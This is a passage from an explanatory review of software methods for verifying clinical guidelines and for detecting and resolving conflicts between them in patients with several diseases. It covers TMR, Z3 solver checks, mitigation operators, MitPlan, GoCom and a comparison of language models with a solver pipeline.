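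The proof succeeded once the researchers assumed that bilirubin was normal when phototherapy ended and still normal after observation, and that the observation lasted less than 24 hours. Medical experts agreed that most newborns meet these conditions, so the panel could have added the exceptions to the text. The indicator and the protocol came from different bodies, so the earlier failed proof had also revealed a conflict between two rulebooks.

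The work took more than a person-year and required a medical expert, someone trained in Asbru and someone trained in KIV. A language model could now draft much of the code, so that figure is probably a poor guide to the effort needed today. People found the anomalies while writing the Asbru model, and the researchers say they can't strictly credit the translation into KIV with improving the protocol. A team with limited time should therefore start with careful modelling and decision tables, and attempt proofs only for properties whose failure would be dangerous.

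### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies to the encoded guideline, which may not match what the panel meant. The jaundice flowchart uses "jaundiced", "clinically jaundiced" and "clinically significant jaundice by medical judgement" without defining them. An encoder could treat all three as the same condition and get a consistent model of a protocol that the Academy never intended. Another encoder could separate them and get a model that passes the same checks but gives different advice.

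The property can be wrong too. Several of Protocure's early proof attempts failed because the researchers had misstated the intention or mistranslated the plans, and the failures revealed these mistakes. A mistake that makes a property easier to prove may never be noticed, so someone with medical knowledge needs to read the property as carefully as the rules.

Only people can check a rulebook's meaning. In *A Computational Method for Systematic Comparison of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, the Dutch and US organisations responsible for the guidelines reviewed and approved the encoded decision trees before the comparison began. Marcos, Berger and colleagues (2001) used the jaundice model for critiquing, which compares what doctors do for particular patients with what the protocol prescribes. A mismatch may come from a mistake in the encoding, a flaw in the protocol or a doctor's error, and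 a clinician who knows the case has to determine which.

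## Finding conflicts between rulebooks

Once each guideline has passed its own checks, the team can compare it with the others. Conflicts are usually less direct than "give aspirin" and "never give aspirin". For example, a hypertension panel may recommend a thiazide to lower blood pressure while a diabetes panel recommends keeping blood glucose down. Only a reader who knows that thiazides can raise glucose will see the conflict. Software can find such conflicts by comparing the effects of treatments. It can also compare the conditions of the rules to find patients for whom one rule recommends a drug and another prohibits it.

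### Comparing the effects of treatments

Early programs could find only the conflicts somebody had listed in advance. In a system by Wilk and colleagues, experts recorded that "start aspirin" and "stop aspirin" can't go together, and a similar clash over insulin would have needed its own entry. In *Inferring Recommendation Interactions in Clinical Guidelines*, Zamborlini, Hoekstra and colleagues set out to replace such lists with a few general rules that work for any drug.

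Their model is called TMR, for Transition-based Medical Recommendation. It splits each recommendation into an action, the change that the action brings about in the patient, and an instruction to pursue or avoid that change. The change, or transition, runs from a state before treatment to a state after it. It can also carry a condition that the treatment doesn't alter, such as an age over 10. One of their test merges contains these two recommendations about aspirin:

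```
Diabetes guideline         PURSUE
  action                   administer aspirin
  transition               risk of blood clots: medium -> low

Osteoarthritis guideline   AVOID
  action                   administer aspirin
  transition               risk of gastrointestinal bleeding: low -> high
```

Studies may find different effects for the same drug, so later versions of TMR treat the link between an action and its effect as a "causation belief". Zamborlini, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing the Detection of Internal and External Interactions in Clinical Guidelines*, use these beliefs to handle conflicting evidence. Čyras and Oliveira (2019), in *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation*, explain that each belief has one value for how likely the action is to produce the effect (such as "often") and another for the level of evidence. Each recommendation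 has a separate strength, from −1 ("must not") to 1 ("must"), with "should" at 0.5. A value of 0.5 is too precise for "should", since readers disagree widely about what the word obliges a doctor to do.

To compare recommendations, the software relies on two definitions. Transitions are similar if they have the same state before and the same state after but come from different actions. They are inverse if each starts where the other ends. From these, it infers six kinds of interaction:

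| Pattern | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue and avoid the same action | Aspirin for inflammation; no aspirin, because of bleeding | Contradiction |
| Pursue a transition and avoid a similar one | An ACE inhibitor to lower blood pressure; no beta-blocker, because it lowers blood pressure | Contradiction |
| Pursue two inverse transitions | An ACE inhibitor to lower blood pressure; midodrine to raise it | Contradiction |
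| Pursue the same action more than once | Aspirin for clots, for pain and for inflammation | Repetition |
| Pursue similar transitions | Aspirin, ibuprofen or naproxen for inflammation | Alternatives |
| Avoid a transition and pursue its inverse | No aspirin, because of bleeding; a proton pump inhibitor to reduce the risk of bleeding | Alternatives |

A clinician has to interpret these labels, because the software uses "alternatives" for cases that a doctor should handle differently. Ibuprofen and naproxen are true alternatives, and a doctor would normally choose one. A proton pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid, can't replace aspirin, but it can make aspirin safer to take.

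The definitions also depend on exact matches. In a guideline on transient ischaemic attack (a mini-stroke), aspirin takes a patient from medium to low risk of further attacks, and dipyridamole takes a patient from high to low risk. The states before treatment differ, so the software reports no link between the two drugs. The panel may have intended this, but the software would also miss a real alternative if one encoder wrote "medium risk" and another wrote "some risk" for the same patients. Zamborlini and colleagues acknowledge that a richer way of matching states would help.

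### Who supplies the effects

The second of their two test merges combined guidelines on osteoarthritis, hypertension and diabetes, and the software found three contradictions. Two of them also appear in the treatment plan for Boyd's hypothetical patient: ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and thiazides can raise blood glucose. The third is that aspirin prevents clots but can cause bleeding.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. The case came from a thesis by Borna Jafarpour, who had already identified the conflicts by hand. Where a guideline didn't mention an unwanted effect, Zamborlini and colleagues added a recommendation to avoid it, and the software then matched the addition against the recommendation to give the drug. They argue that this differs from listing conflicts, because a team enters each effect once and can reuse it in every later merge. This does save work, because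 once the hypertension guideline contains a warning about ibuprofen, it will clash with any other guideline that recommends ibuprofen, including any encoded later.

However, a warning about ibuprofen doesn't cover naproxen, which is in the same family of anti-inflammatory drugs. *Analyzing recommendations interactions in clinical guidelines* (Zamborlini, Da Silveira and colleagues, 2015) adds a hierarchy of actions, so a single entry can cover the whole family. The hierarchy also reveals conflicts between general and specific advice. If one guideline recommends an anti-inflammatory drug and another advises against aspirin, the software can flag the conflict only if the hierarchy lists aspirin as an anti-inflammatory drug. The conflict is only partial, because another drug in the family might satisfy both guidelines.

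The TMR model detected repetition that Jafarpour's method missed. Jafarpour had resolved the conflicts one pair of guidelines at a time, and each solution looked reasonable, but together they recommended the painkiller tramadol four times. One of the four entries used tramadol in place of aspirin to prevent blood clots. Tramadol is an opioid and not a treatment for clots, but the software accepted the entry as an alternative because it checks how entries relate to each other and cannot check whether they are true.

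The software looks up drug interactions in DrugBank, a public database. DrugBank listed an interaction between aspirin and ibuprofen that none of the three guidelines included. The software then searched aspirin's drug category for replacements and suggested epoprostenol. Doctors mainly give epoprostenol by continuous infusion for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, so few would consider it a substitute for daily aspirin. Searching by category is a reasonable way to generate candidates, but a pharmacist would still have to review them.

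Both test merges used simplified guidelines and left out doses and timing. Two drugs with opposite effects conflict only while both are active, so a tool that ignores time will flag some pairs that never overlap. Zamborlini, Da Silveira and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing interactions on combining multiple clinical guidelines*, later tried the approach with experts on the rehabilitation of breast cancer patients and considered the results promising. It is still unclear how many of the conflicts in a set of complete guidelines the rules would find.

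TMR has no method for choosing which recommendation a doctor should follow, and it holds no data about individual patients. Other researchers have added both. For example, *ROAD2H* (Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues, 2023) describes software that uses TMR for lung patients at a Serbian hospital.

### Following two pathways at once

A treatment can also change what a doctor may do next. Litchfield, Turner and colleagues (2022) modelled this in *Automated conflict resolution for patients with multiple morbidity* for two common conditions, osteoarthritis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a group of lung diseases that make breathing difficult. They cite an estimate that up to 420,000 people in the UK have both.

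They drew each NICE guideline as a flowchart in a notation that companies use for business processes, and extended it so that each step could read and change facts about the patient. In simplified form, one step looks like this:

```
step:    prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug
guard:   NSAIDS < 1        (only if the patient takes none)
data:    NSAIDS + 1        (afterwards, count one more)
```

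The software joins the two flowcharts so that the patient follows both at the same time. It translates them, along with the patient's details and warnings from the *British National Formulary*, into logical conditions for Z3, a satisfiability solver. Z3 checks whether any assignment of values makes all the conditions true together, and it handles numbers as well as yes-or-no facts. If the patient reaches a step that the conditions don't allow, the software highlights that point on the flowchart.

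It found that anti-inflammatory drugs for osteoarthritis clashed with corticosteroids for COPD. The team also highlighted a clash with roflumilast, another COPD drug. Lifestyle advice conflicted too. Patients with osteoarthritis should be more active and lose weight, but activity can leave patients with COPD breathless. Rehabilitation programmes for COPD also include exercise, so this conflict is probably about how much exercise is safe and who supervises it. A doctor would still want to know about it, but a tool that checked only drugs would miss it.

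The prototype was also meant to catch clashes between appointments, but the published results cover only drugs and lifestyle. A panel of experienced clinicians confirmed that the conflicts were clinically relevant. Litchfield and colleagues don't report how many clinicians took part or how many conflicts they reviewed, and the test used only short excerpts from the two guidelines. The test shows that the method can produce sensible warnings, but not how many conflicts the method misses.

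One of the warnings came from the model itself. If a patient already takes an anti-inflammatory drug, the guard blocks the step that prescribes one, so the patient can't continue along the osteoarthritis pathway, which no panel intended. The researchers suggest that the step may need to be optional. That change would correct the encoding and is unrelated to COPD.

### Comparing the conditions of two rules

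Xie and Du also use Z3, but they compare rules in pairs instead of following a patient through a pathway. Two rules conflict if some patient could meet both conditions and one rule allows a drug that the other prohibits. If the actions concern the same drug but differ only in degree, as "recommend" and "consider" do, the rules disagree but do not conflict.

Their main example concerns SGLT2 inhibitors, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and also to protect the heart and kidneys:

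```
P:  type 2 diabetes AND chronic kidney disease
    AND filtration rate between 30 and 45
    => recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor

Q:  symptomatic hypotension
    => contraindicate SGLT2 inhibitors
```

Hypotension is low blood pressure, and "symptomatic" means that the patient notices it, for example by feeling faint. To classify the pair, the solver searches for three patients:

| Condition to satisfy | A patient who satisfies it |
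|---|---|
| P and Q | Diabetes, kidney disease, filtration rate of 40, symptomatic hypotension |
| P and not Q | The same patient without hypotension |
| Q and not P | Symptomatic hypotension, no diabetes |

Each of the three combinations ("P and Q", "P and not Q", "Q and not P") can occur in a patient, so the two groups overlap and neither contains the other. Because the actions are opposed, this is an overlap conflict. If no patient could satisfy "P and not Q", everyone covered by P would also be covered by Q, and the pair would be a subset conflict. If "Q and not P" were also impossible, the conflict would be direct. If no patient could satisfy "P and Q", the rules would never apply to the same patient and there would be no conflict.

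These tests are exact, and a computer can run them quickly on thousands of pairs. But a solver has no built-in medical knowledge, so it will report conflicts for patients who can't exist unless the encoder rules out impossible combinations. ONCOCIN's checker had a similar problem when it reported gaps in the rules for pregnant men.

### Twelve guidelines on one class of drugs

Xie and Du applied the tests to 12 Chinese guidelines that cover SGLT2 inhibitors. They chose these drugs because diabetes, heart and kidney specialists all prescribe them but worry about different risks. Diabetes specialists tell doctors to stop the drug at signs of ketosis, a build-up of acids in the blood. Heart specialists are mainly concerned with low blood pressure. Kidney specialists expect a temporary fall in the kidneys' filtration rate when treatment starts and don't consider it a reason to stop.

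A chain of agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 translated the recommendations into rules. One agent matched medical terms to standard codes, another turned them into testable facts such as "takes insulin", and a third assembled the rules. One of the two researchers, who has training in medicine and data science, then compared 565 rules with the original text. A rule counted as correct only if every condition and the action matched, and 80.1% passed.

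More than half of the errors were missing context. For example, a recommendation might appear under the heading "Treatment for T2DM", and the resulting rule would leave out the condition that the patient has type 2 diabetes. This kind of error matters a great deal when looking for conflicts. A rule that has lost a condition covers too many patients, so it overlaps with more of the other rules and produces false alarms. The researchers corrected the errors by hand before counting conflicts:

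| Kind of conflict | Pairs of rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 2,442 | 94.1% |
| Subset | 115 | 4.4% |
| Direct | 37 | 1.4% |

Their abstract gives the overlap share as 90.6%, which doesn't match these counts. Either way, overlap conflicts far outnumber the rest, and someone searching the guidelines for direct contradictions would have found very few.

The example of a direct conflict is serious. For patients on dialysis or with a filtration rate below 15, doctors should continue the drug under one rule and stop it under another. The example of a subset conflict is weaker. One rule contraindicates metformin, a common diabetes drug, when the filtration rate is below 30, and the other advises against it below 45. A doctor who doesn't prescribe metformin to a patient with a rate of 25 has followed both. By Xie and Du's definitions this should be a disagreement, and their benchmark combines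 conflicts and disagreements under one label in both the subset and direct categories. So the number of true contradictions in those categories could be well below 152.

The overlap figure counts pairs of rules, not separate medical questions. If 60 rules recommend a drug to various groups and 40 prohibit it in various circumstances, they can form up to 2,400 pairs, many of which would raise the same question, such as what to do about low blood pressure. Guidelines about one class of drugs will produce especially many pairs, so the total is weak evidence of how often guidelines conflict in medicine generally.

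### The comparison with language models

Xie and Du also tested whether language models could find the conflicts without a solver. The models and the automated pipeline classified the same pairs of rules, this time with no human corrections to the pipeline. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, 2PR / (P + R).

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with solver | 0.826 | 0.898 | 0.861 |
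| GPT-5 | 0.750 | 0.186 | 0.298 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.224 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.750 | 0.093 | 0.165 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.727 | 0.082 | 0.148 |

GPT-5 was usually right when it reported a conflict, but it reported very few. It found 18 of the benchmark's 97 conflicts, a recall of 0.186. Adding unrelated rules to the prompt, as a retrieval system might do by accident, lowered every model's scores further.

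The first and last rows make the most informative comparison because both use DeepSeek-V3.1. The model did far better when it only had to translate the rules and a solver compared them. The gap was much smaller on pairs of rules with the same advice, where similar wording is a useful clue (0.729 against 0.616).

The size of the advantage is doubtful, though. The researchers drew the benchmark from the pipeline's own output, and clinical experts then corrected the labels. A conflict that the pipeline missed entirely was unlikely to enter the benchmark as a conflict, so the pipeline's measured recall is probably too high. To keep the benchmark balanced, the researchers included all 37 direct conflicts but only 20 of the 2,442 overlap conflicts, so the scores depend mostly on the kinds of conflict that are rare in practice. A language model that sensibly judged the two metformin rules to be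 compatible would also have lost a point.

The models are also out of date, as all of them appeared in 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them. A comparison with four older models on 226 pairs can't establish Xie and Du's conclusion that translating text into logic is "the only reliable path" to finding conflicts. A solver's more lasting advantages are that it returns the same answer every time and can produce an example patient for a doctor to check.

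### Conflicts that are really exceptions

Many of the overlap conflicts may not be conflicts at all. When a kidney panel recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, it doesn't mean that doctors should give the drug to someone who keeps fainting from low blood pressure. It expects them to check for contraindications first, as they would with any drug. The rule has two possible readings:

```
strict:    diabetes AND kidney disease
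           => recommend
default:   diabetes AND kidney disease AND no contraindication
           => recommend
```

The rule conflicts with the one about hypotension under the strict reading but not under the default reading, because then no patient can meet both conditions. An encoder who applied the default reading to every recommendation would remove a large part of the 2,442 overlap conflicts without any panel changing its advice.

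Xie and Du seem to have anticipated this. Their formal definitions of subset and overlap conflicts exclude pairs that meet a condition called "SpecPrior", presumably short for priority of the specific rule. But they never define SpecPrior, and it evidently doesn't exclude every contraindication, because their count still includes the hypotension example. Its role in overlap conflicts is also unclear, since specificity can't settle them. Without the definition, readers can't tell how many of the reported conflicts are ordinary exceptions.

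The default reading can't be applied everywhere either. It builds in the precedence rule that prohibitions override permissions, and that rule can do harm, as with warfarin for patients who fall often. The encoder would also be applying the rule before anyone had noticed the conflict and could discuss it.

It is better to check what the recommending panel wrote. If the kidney guideline lists symptomatic hypotension as a reason not to give the drug, the two panels agree and the encoder should add the exception to the rule. If the panel discussed the risk and recommended the drug anyway, perhaps at a lower dose, the conflict is real. Often the guideline won't mention the risk. The team can then ask the panel, or mark the pair as a probable exception for a clinician to confirm.

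An omission can also make two guidelines seem to conflict when they don't. For heart failure, the heart specialists recommend four kinds of drug, including beta-blockers. The kidney specialists recommend a similar combination for kidney disease but don't mention beta-blockers. A patient with both diseases can take all four, so there is no conflict to resolve unless the software treats the omission as advice against beta-blockers.

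### Conflicts among three rules

Comparing rules in pairs misses conflicts that arise only when three rules apply together. Suppose an arthritis guideline requires doctors to treat severe pain with an anti-inflammatory drug or an opioid, a kidney guideline prohibits anti-inflammatory drugs, and a guideline on falls prohibits opioids. A doctor can follow any two of these rules but not all three. The rules are invented, but all three could plausibly apply to an elderly patient.

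| Rules that apply | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|
| Arthritis and kidney disease | Give an opioid |
| Arthritis and falls | Give an anti-inflammatory drug |
| Kidney disease and falls | Give neither |
| All three | Nothing satisfies the rules |

Every pair passes, but a patient with all three problems has no permitted treatment. Checking in pairs misses this conflict, but a solver can find it. Z3 can check all the rules that apply to one patient together, detect that they can't all be satisfied, and identify a group of rules responsible.

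The encoder also has to preserve the "or" in the arthritis rule. Xie and Du store an action as a list of drugs, each with its own permission, so the rule would probably become a recommendation for both drugs. The software would then report a conflict between arthritis and kidney disease, although an opioid would satisfy both rules, and another between arthritis and falls. Both would be false alarms, and the software would still not show that a patient with all three problems has no option left.

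Doses can add up in the same way. Suppose three guidelines each lead to 1.5 grams of acetaminophen a day and the safe maximum is 4 grams. Any two prescriptions total 3 grams, which is safe, but all three total 4.5. Zamborlini and colleagues point out that checking in pairs can't find such overdoses. Their software doesn't add up the doses, but it groups every recommendation for the same drug into a single repetition, so a doctor would see all three together. A later version, described in Zamborlini, Hoekstra and colleagues (2017), *Generalizing the detection of clinical guideline interactions enhanced with LOD*, uses public databases of drugs and side effects to look for interactions among more than two drugs.

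To find conflicts among three or more rules, the team can take the combinations of diseases that occur in its own records, collect all the rules that apply to each combination, and have the solver check each collection as a whole. This makes more sense than checking every group of three, because 565 rules form about 29.9 million such groups, and a conflict might appear only when four rules are combined. The method will miss disease combinations that are missing from the records, so the software should run the same check whenever a new patient arrives.

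### Deciding which conflicts to read first

Comparing 565 rules even two at a time takes 565 × 564 / 2 = 159,330 comparisons. A computer can handle that easily, and only 2,594 of the pairs, fewer than 2%, turned out to conflict. But people still have to read those pairs. At five minutes each, that would take a clinician 216 hours, or more than five working weeks, for guidelines on a single class of drugs.

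Grouping the pairs first would save most of this time. If 30 rules recommend a drug and one rule prohibits it in hypotension, a clinician can probably settle all 30 pairs with one decision and then check for exceptions. Xie and Du also found 73 pairs of rules that give the same advice for the same or nested groups of patients. Removing such duplicates before the comparison would shorten the list further.

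The team can then rank the groups by how many patients each affects and how much harm a wrong choice could do. A rare conflict over a drug that could kill someone deserves attention before a common one over the timing of a blood test. Litchfield and colleagues suggest building a library of conflicts for the most frequent combinations of diseases, so that clinicians can look them up during treatment. The library would also let several hospitals share the work of reviewing conflicts.

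### What neither comparison can find

Under Xie and Du's definitions, two rules about different drugs are independent and can never conflict. Their tests would therefore miss all 133 drug–drug interactions that Dumbreck and colleagues found for the diabetes guideline. TMR can find many such interactions through DrugBank, but it can't find those missing from the database.

Teams have fewer sources to consult outside drug treatment, so they will have to write much of the background knowledge about diet, exercise and appointments themselves. Xie and Du's pipeline keeps only recommendations about drugs, so the conflict over weight-bearing exercise for patients with osteoporosis and nerve damage would not reach the solver. Litchfield and colleagues could detect a clash over exercise only because their flowcharts included lifestyle advice and their conditions defined more activity and less activity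 as incompatible.

Comparing effects and comparing conditions also miss different problems, so it is worth doing both. Suppose one rule gives an ACE inhibitor, which lowers blood pressure, only when blood pressure is high, and another gives midodrine, which raises it, only when blood pressure is low. No patient meets both conditions at once, so a solver comparing the conditions will report no conflict. A comparison of effects will flag the pair, and a doctor may then notice that the patient needs midodrine because the ACE inhibitor dose is too high. Conversely, if the encoder has left out the contraindication for SGLT2 inhibitors in hypotension, the software can't find that conflict by comparing conditions, but it may find it by comparing effects if someone has recorded that the drugs can lower blood pressure.

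## Resolving conflicts for a particular patient

Suppose a patient with a duodenal ulcer, an open sore just below the stomach, has a transient ischaemic attack (TIA). One guideline calls for aspirin, which lowers the risk of a stroke by preventing clots. The other calls for stopping aspirin because it can make the ulcer bleed. A precedence rule would select one instruction and leave the patient at risk of either a stroke or bleeding. Most doctors would look for another option, such as a different anti-clotting drug, or aspirin with a drug that protects against bleeding.

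Researchers use the term mitigation for settling a conflict by replacing, adding, delaying or dropping a treatment. This is often better than choosing one recommendation over the other, because panels usually care more about the result of a treatment than about which drug achieves it. The stroke panel wants fewer clots and would probably accept another drug that prevents them. But the new plan appears in neither guideline, so someone else has to know that it is safe. A substitute that suits one patient may harm another, so the software has to work from the individual patient's record.

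### Two guidelines with no joint solution

Szymon Wilk, Martin Michalowski and colleagues developed a method for resolving these conflicts in *Mitigation of adverse interactions in pairs of clinical practice guidelines* (2013), and several later papers reuse their ulcer case. It uses constraint logic programming, in which a programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver searches for values that meet all of them. The software treats each guideline as a flowchart and turns every path through it into a condition. An action is true if the doctor should carry it out and false if not.

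Merhej, Schockaert and colleagues, in *Generating Conflict-Free Treatments for Patients with Comorbidity using ASP*, give the details for a patient whose ulcer has healed and whose TIA symptoms have gone. These facts leave one path through the ulcer guideline and two through the TIA guideline. In simplified form, the conditions are:

```
Ulcer    stop aspirin AND proton pump inhibitor AND self-care

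TIA      (aspirin AND no dipyridamole AND primary care referral)
         OR
         (aspirin AND dipyridamole AND neurology referral)

Safety   NOT (aspirin AND stop aspirin)
```

The choice between the two TIA paths depends on the patient's stroke risk, and patients at elevated risk also get dipyridamole. Both include aspirin, but the ulcer path stops it. No set of values can meet all three conditions, so the solver fails.

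The software then looks up which actions caused the failure, here "aspirin" and "stop aspirin", and searches for a revision operator that covers them. A revision operator is a stored instruction for changing the plan. Two of them fit this case:

```
IF    aspirin AND no dipyridamole
THEN  replace aspirin with clopidogrel

IF    aspirin AND dipyridamole
THEN  keep both, with a proton pump inhibitor
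```

Each operator also cancels the instruction to stop aspirin. After each change, the software runs the solver again. For a patient at lower risk of stroke, it finds a plan with clopidogrel (another drug that prevents clots), a proton pump inhibitor, self-care and a referral to primary care. For a patient at elevated risk, the plan has aspirin, dipyridamole, the proton pump inhibitor, self-care and a neurology referral. If the software runs out of operators before finding a solution, it reports failure.

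In this case the ulcer guideline itself includes the instruction to stop aspirin. Often neither guideline mentions the danger. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Comorbid Diseases*, Wilk, Michalowski and colleagues handle such cases with interaction operators, which are stored statements that certain facts and actions must not occur together. Their example is a patient with a deep vein clot and hypertensive urgency, a severe rise in blood pressure without organ damage. The patient has reacted badly to heparin, the usual treatment for the clot, so the clot guideline calls for a different anticoagulant, which could cause bleeding inside the skull while the blood pressure is so high.

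The interaction operator makes the solver fail instead of returning the dangerous plan. A revision operator then replaces the anticoagulant with a filter that a doctor places in a large vein to catch clots, and the solver succeeds. But very high blood pressure may last only a day or two, so a doctor might prefer to lower it and then start the anticoagulant rather than implant a filter. This model can't represent that plan because its actions have no timing. It also handles only two guidelines at once and can't adjust doses.

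### Doses and missing facts

In *Using First-Order Logic to Represent Clinical Practice Guidelines*, the same group (Michalowski, Wilk and colleagues) rewrote the ulcer case in first-order logic, a language that can describe properties and relations, such as a drug's dose or the order of two steps. In this version, one operator can make several changes at once. For a patient on aspirin and dipyridamole, it adds a proton pump inhibitor and cuts the aspirin from 300 mg to 250 mg. They cite no clinical source for the lower dose.

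The patient's record in the example doesn't state the risk of stroke or whether the ulcer has healed. To complete the plan, the software assumes that the risk is elevated and the ulcer hasn't healed. It lists these assumptions, and the doctor is supposed to check them, enter any new information and run the program again.

By the paper's definition, an operator applies only if its condition holds in every plan that fits the record. The record doesn't state the risk of stroke, so a plan without dipyridamole should still be possible, and the operator for patients on dipyridamole seems not to apply. This is a small slip in a worked example, but in a clinic, a patient at low risk could get an extra drug because the software supplied the missing value. If the treatment depends on an unknown fact, it would be safer for the software to ask for it before proposing anything.

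### Choosing among several fixes

Often more than one operator applies to a conflict. Merhej and colleagues criticise an earlier program that could apply several to the same conflict, which gives the patient more drugs, some for the same purpose. Their own program applies one at a time and ranks the resulting plans by their total drug interaction score, lowest first. It looks up each pair of drugs on a public website and scores the interaction 0 for none, 1 for minor, 2 for moderate and 3 for major.

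To test this, they added two more operators to the ulcer case, one that adds vitamin B12 and one that adds flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women. The program produced four plans:

| Drugs in the plan | Penalty | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, dipyridamole, proton pump inhibitor | 1 | 1 |
| Aspirin, proton pump inhibitor, vitamin B12 | 2 | 2 |
| Clopidogrel, proton pump inhibitor | 3 | 3 |
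| Aspirin, proton pump inhibitor, flibanserin | 3 | 3 |

The penalty for the clopidogrel plan is useful because the website lists a major interaction between clopidogrel and the proton pump inhibitor, so the standard fix for one conflict creates another. But the overall ranking makes little medical sense. The program ranks vitamin B12 above clopidogrel and ties flibanserin with clopidogrel, though neither vitamin B12 nor flibanserin treats an ulcer or prevents a stroke. The researchers presumably chose those two only to test the program.

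A subtler problem is that the top plan belongs to the path for patients at elevated risk of stroke, and this patient's risk is unknown. The program in effect chose between the two paths by counting drug interactions, whereas a doctor would assess the patient's stroke risk. A score like this is good for warning about the side effects of a fix, but it isn't a sound basis for choosing the treatment because it ignores how well each plan prevents strokes and bleeding.

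### Planning with time, cost and preferences

In *Comprehensive mitigation framework for concurrent application of multiple clinical practice guidelines*, Wilk, Michalowski and colleagues extended the logical method to handle more than two guidelines and to include patients' preferences. *MitPlan*, from the same group, then treated conflict resolution as a planning problem. Each action has a start time and a duration, and the doctor decides how far ahead to plan. The software searches for the cheapest sequence of actions that avoids the conflicts.

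Timing matters in another ulcer case, from *Monitoring Hybrid Process Specifications with Conflict Management* (2021). The patient has an ulcer caused by the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and a blood clot in a vein. The ulcer guideline leads to the antibiotic amoxicillin and the clot guideline to warfarin, but amoxicillin strengthens warfarin's effect and raises the risk of bleeding. The two drugs conflict if timing is ignored, but a planner that accounts for it could look for a schedule in which they don't overlap, perhaps with another anticoagulant during the short course of antibiotics.

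If no such schedule exists, the doctor has to break one of the rules. The 2021 paper proposes comparing the penalties for breaking each. It assumes that skipping amoxicillin carries a high penalty, because there are few good alternatives for this kind of ulcer. The option with the lowest penalty may therefore be to give both drugs despite the safety rule, presumably with more frequent blood tests. A solver that treats every rule as absolute can't reach this answer and would only report a failure.

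MitPlan's costs can include the price of treatment, the cost of changing the original plan and a penalty for anything the patient dislikes. For example, one plan might cost $300 but need daily injections, while another costs $500 and needs only tablets. If the penalty for injections is $100, the first plan has the lower total, at $400 against $500. If the penalty is $250, the first plan's total rises to $550 and the second plan is chosen. Someone has to put a dollar value on the patient's dislike of needles, and the patient may never see that number.

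The first version of MitPlan applied revisions one after another, so the resulting plan could depend on their order. A second version considers all the revisions together. *Using graph rewriting to operationalize medical knowledge* (2023) describes the group's later use of graph rewriting, which changes parts of the flowchart directly.

### Merging while treatment is under way

A correct treatment plan may become wrong within days because a test result arrives or an appointment is delayed. To handle such changes, the software in *Providing Comorbid Decision Support via the Integration of Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Van Woensel, Abidi and colleagues, 2019) merges guidelines while the doctor is treating the patient. It tracks whether each task is inactive, active, started, completed, delayed or discarded. Medical staff write policies for particular conflicts, and the software applies or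 reverses them as the patient's situation changes.

One policy deals with the conflict over thiazides in patients with diabetes. It normally lowers the thiazide dose, but it switches the patient to a loop diuretic if their kidneys are clearing waste slowly and they also need to lose excess fluid. The software chooses between these options when the treatment is due, using the patient's latest results.

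Another policy groups tests into a single hospital visit. The software can hold back a test that is ready if

```
time now + longest safe delay >= expected time of the other test
```

For example, if a heart scan can safely wait 10 days and a lung test is due in 7, the software delays the scan. If the lung test then slips to day 12, the scan can't safely wait for it and goes ahead. The software also cancels the delay if a doctor's decision makes the lung test unnecessary.

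Delays can also cause problems when a team merges guidelines in advance. Suppose two guidelines call for the same task and the team deletes the copy scheduled for later. If the remaining copy runs late, everything that depended on the deleted one has to wait. Van Woensel and colleagues keep both copies until the patient reaches one, then discard the other.

This works well for two identical blood tests. It is less convincing for the paper's own example, in which arthritis and diabetes guidelines both recommend an anti-inflammatory drug and the patient should get only one. A diabetes guideline may recommend low-dose aspirin to prevent clots, while an arthritis guideline may recommend ibuprofen for pain. If the patient reaches the ibuprofen step first and the software discards the aspirin as a duplicate, the patient misses the drug meant to prevent clots. The software needs information about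 what each task is for before it treats two tasks as equivalent.

### Starting from the goals of treatment

GoCom, described in *Towards a goal-oriented methodology for clinical-guideline-based management recommendations*, builds a tree of goals, such as healing an ulcer or preventing osteoporosis, for each of a patient's diseases. The guidelines are written in PROforma, with extra codes for the goal and physical effects of each treatment. When the patient develops a new problem, a program called the Controller compares the goals for that problem with the existing ones. If some are incompatible, it searches the guidelines for other ways to reach them and produces alternative plans, with an explanation of each.

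GoCom detects only two kinds of conflict: when one guideline recommends starting a drug and another recommends stopping that drug or one in its class, and when two guidelines' recommendations are meant to have opposite effects, such as raising and lowering blood pressure. GoCom would catch the conflict over aspirin and the ulcer, but it would miss a dangerous interaction between two drugs if the danger is unrelated to either guideline's goals. Its design does allow for more kinds of checks.

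GoCom has some of the best evidence of usefulness in this field. Three clinicians checked its output on three cases. Then, in two studies, medical students wrote treatment plans for complex patients, both with GoCom and without it.

| Study | Participants | Cases | Completeness without → with GoCom | Correctness without → with GoCom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10 final-stage students | 2 | 0.44 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.98 |
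| Second study | 27 students and interns | 6 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.68 → 0.83 |

Every improvement was statistically significant except correctness in the pilot, where the students had done well without help. The larger gains were in completeness. Without GoCom, participants mostly wrote down sensible treatments but left out much of the plan, and GoCom helped them notice what was missing.

The results are encouraging, but the participants were near the start of their careers and the patients were hypothetical. An experienced doctor would probably forget less and so gain less from GoCom. The cases also came from the people who built GoCom, and its advantage would shrink on conflicts that it can't detect. The scores with GoCom, 0.78 and 0.83, are still too low for anyone to use the plans without a further check.

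### Weighing arguments and preferences

When two plans are both medically defensible, the choice may depend on the patient's wishes. Čyras and Oliveira designed their method around the Ariadne principles, a set of recommendations for treating multimorbidity. These call for doctors to assess interactions, agree priorities with the patient and then fit the plan to that person. The principles don't include a method for settling conflicts, so Čyras and Oliveira use argumentation, a branch of logic that models which claims count against others. The software then works out which sets of claims can be accepted together.

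The software treats "follow this recommendation" as an assumption that other recommendations can attack. Suppose one guideline recommends aspirin and another advises against it because of bleeding. Each recommendation attacks the other, so the patient can follow either but not both. If the patient prefers aspirin, the software reverses the attack against it, and only the recommendation to take it remains. When preferences leave several options, the software compares how well each serves the treatment goals, which the clinician has ranked by importance.

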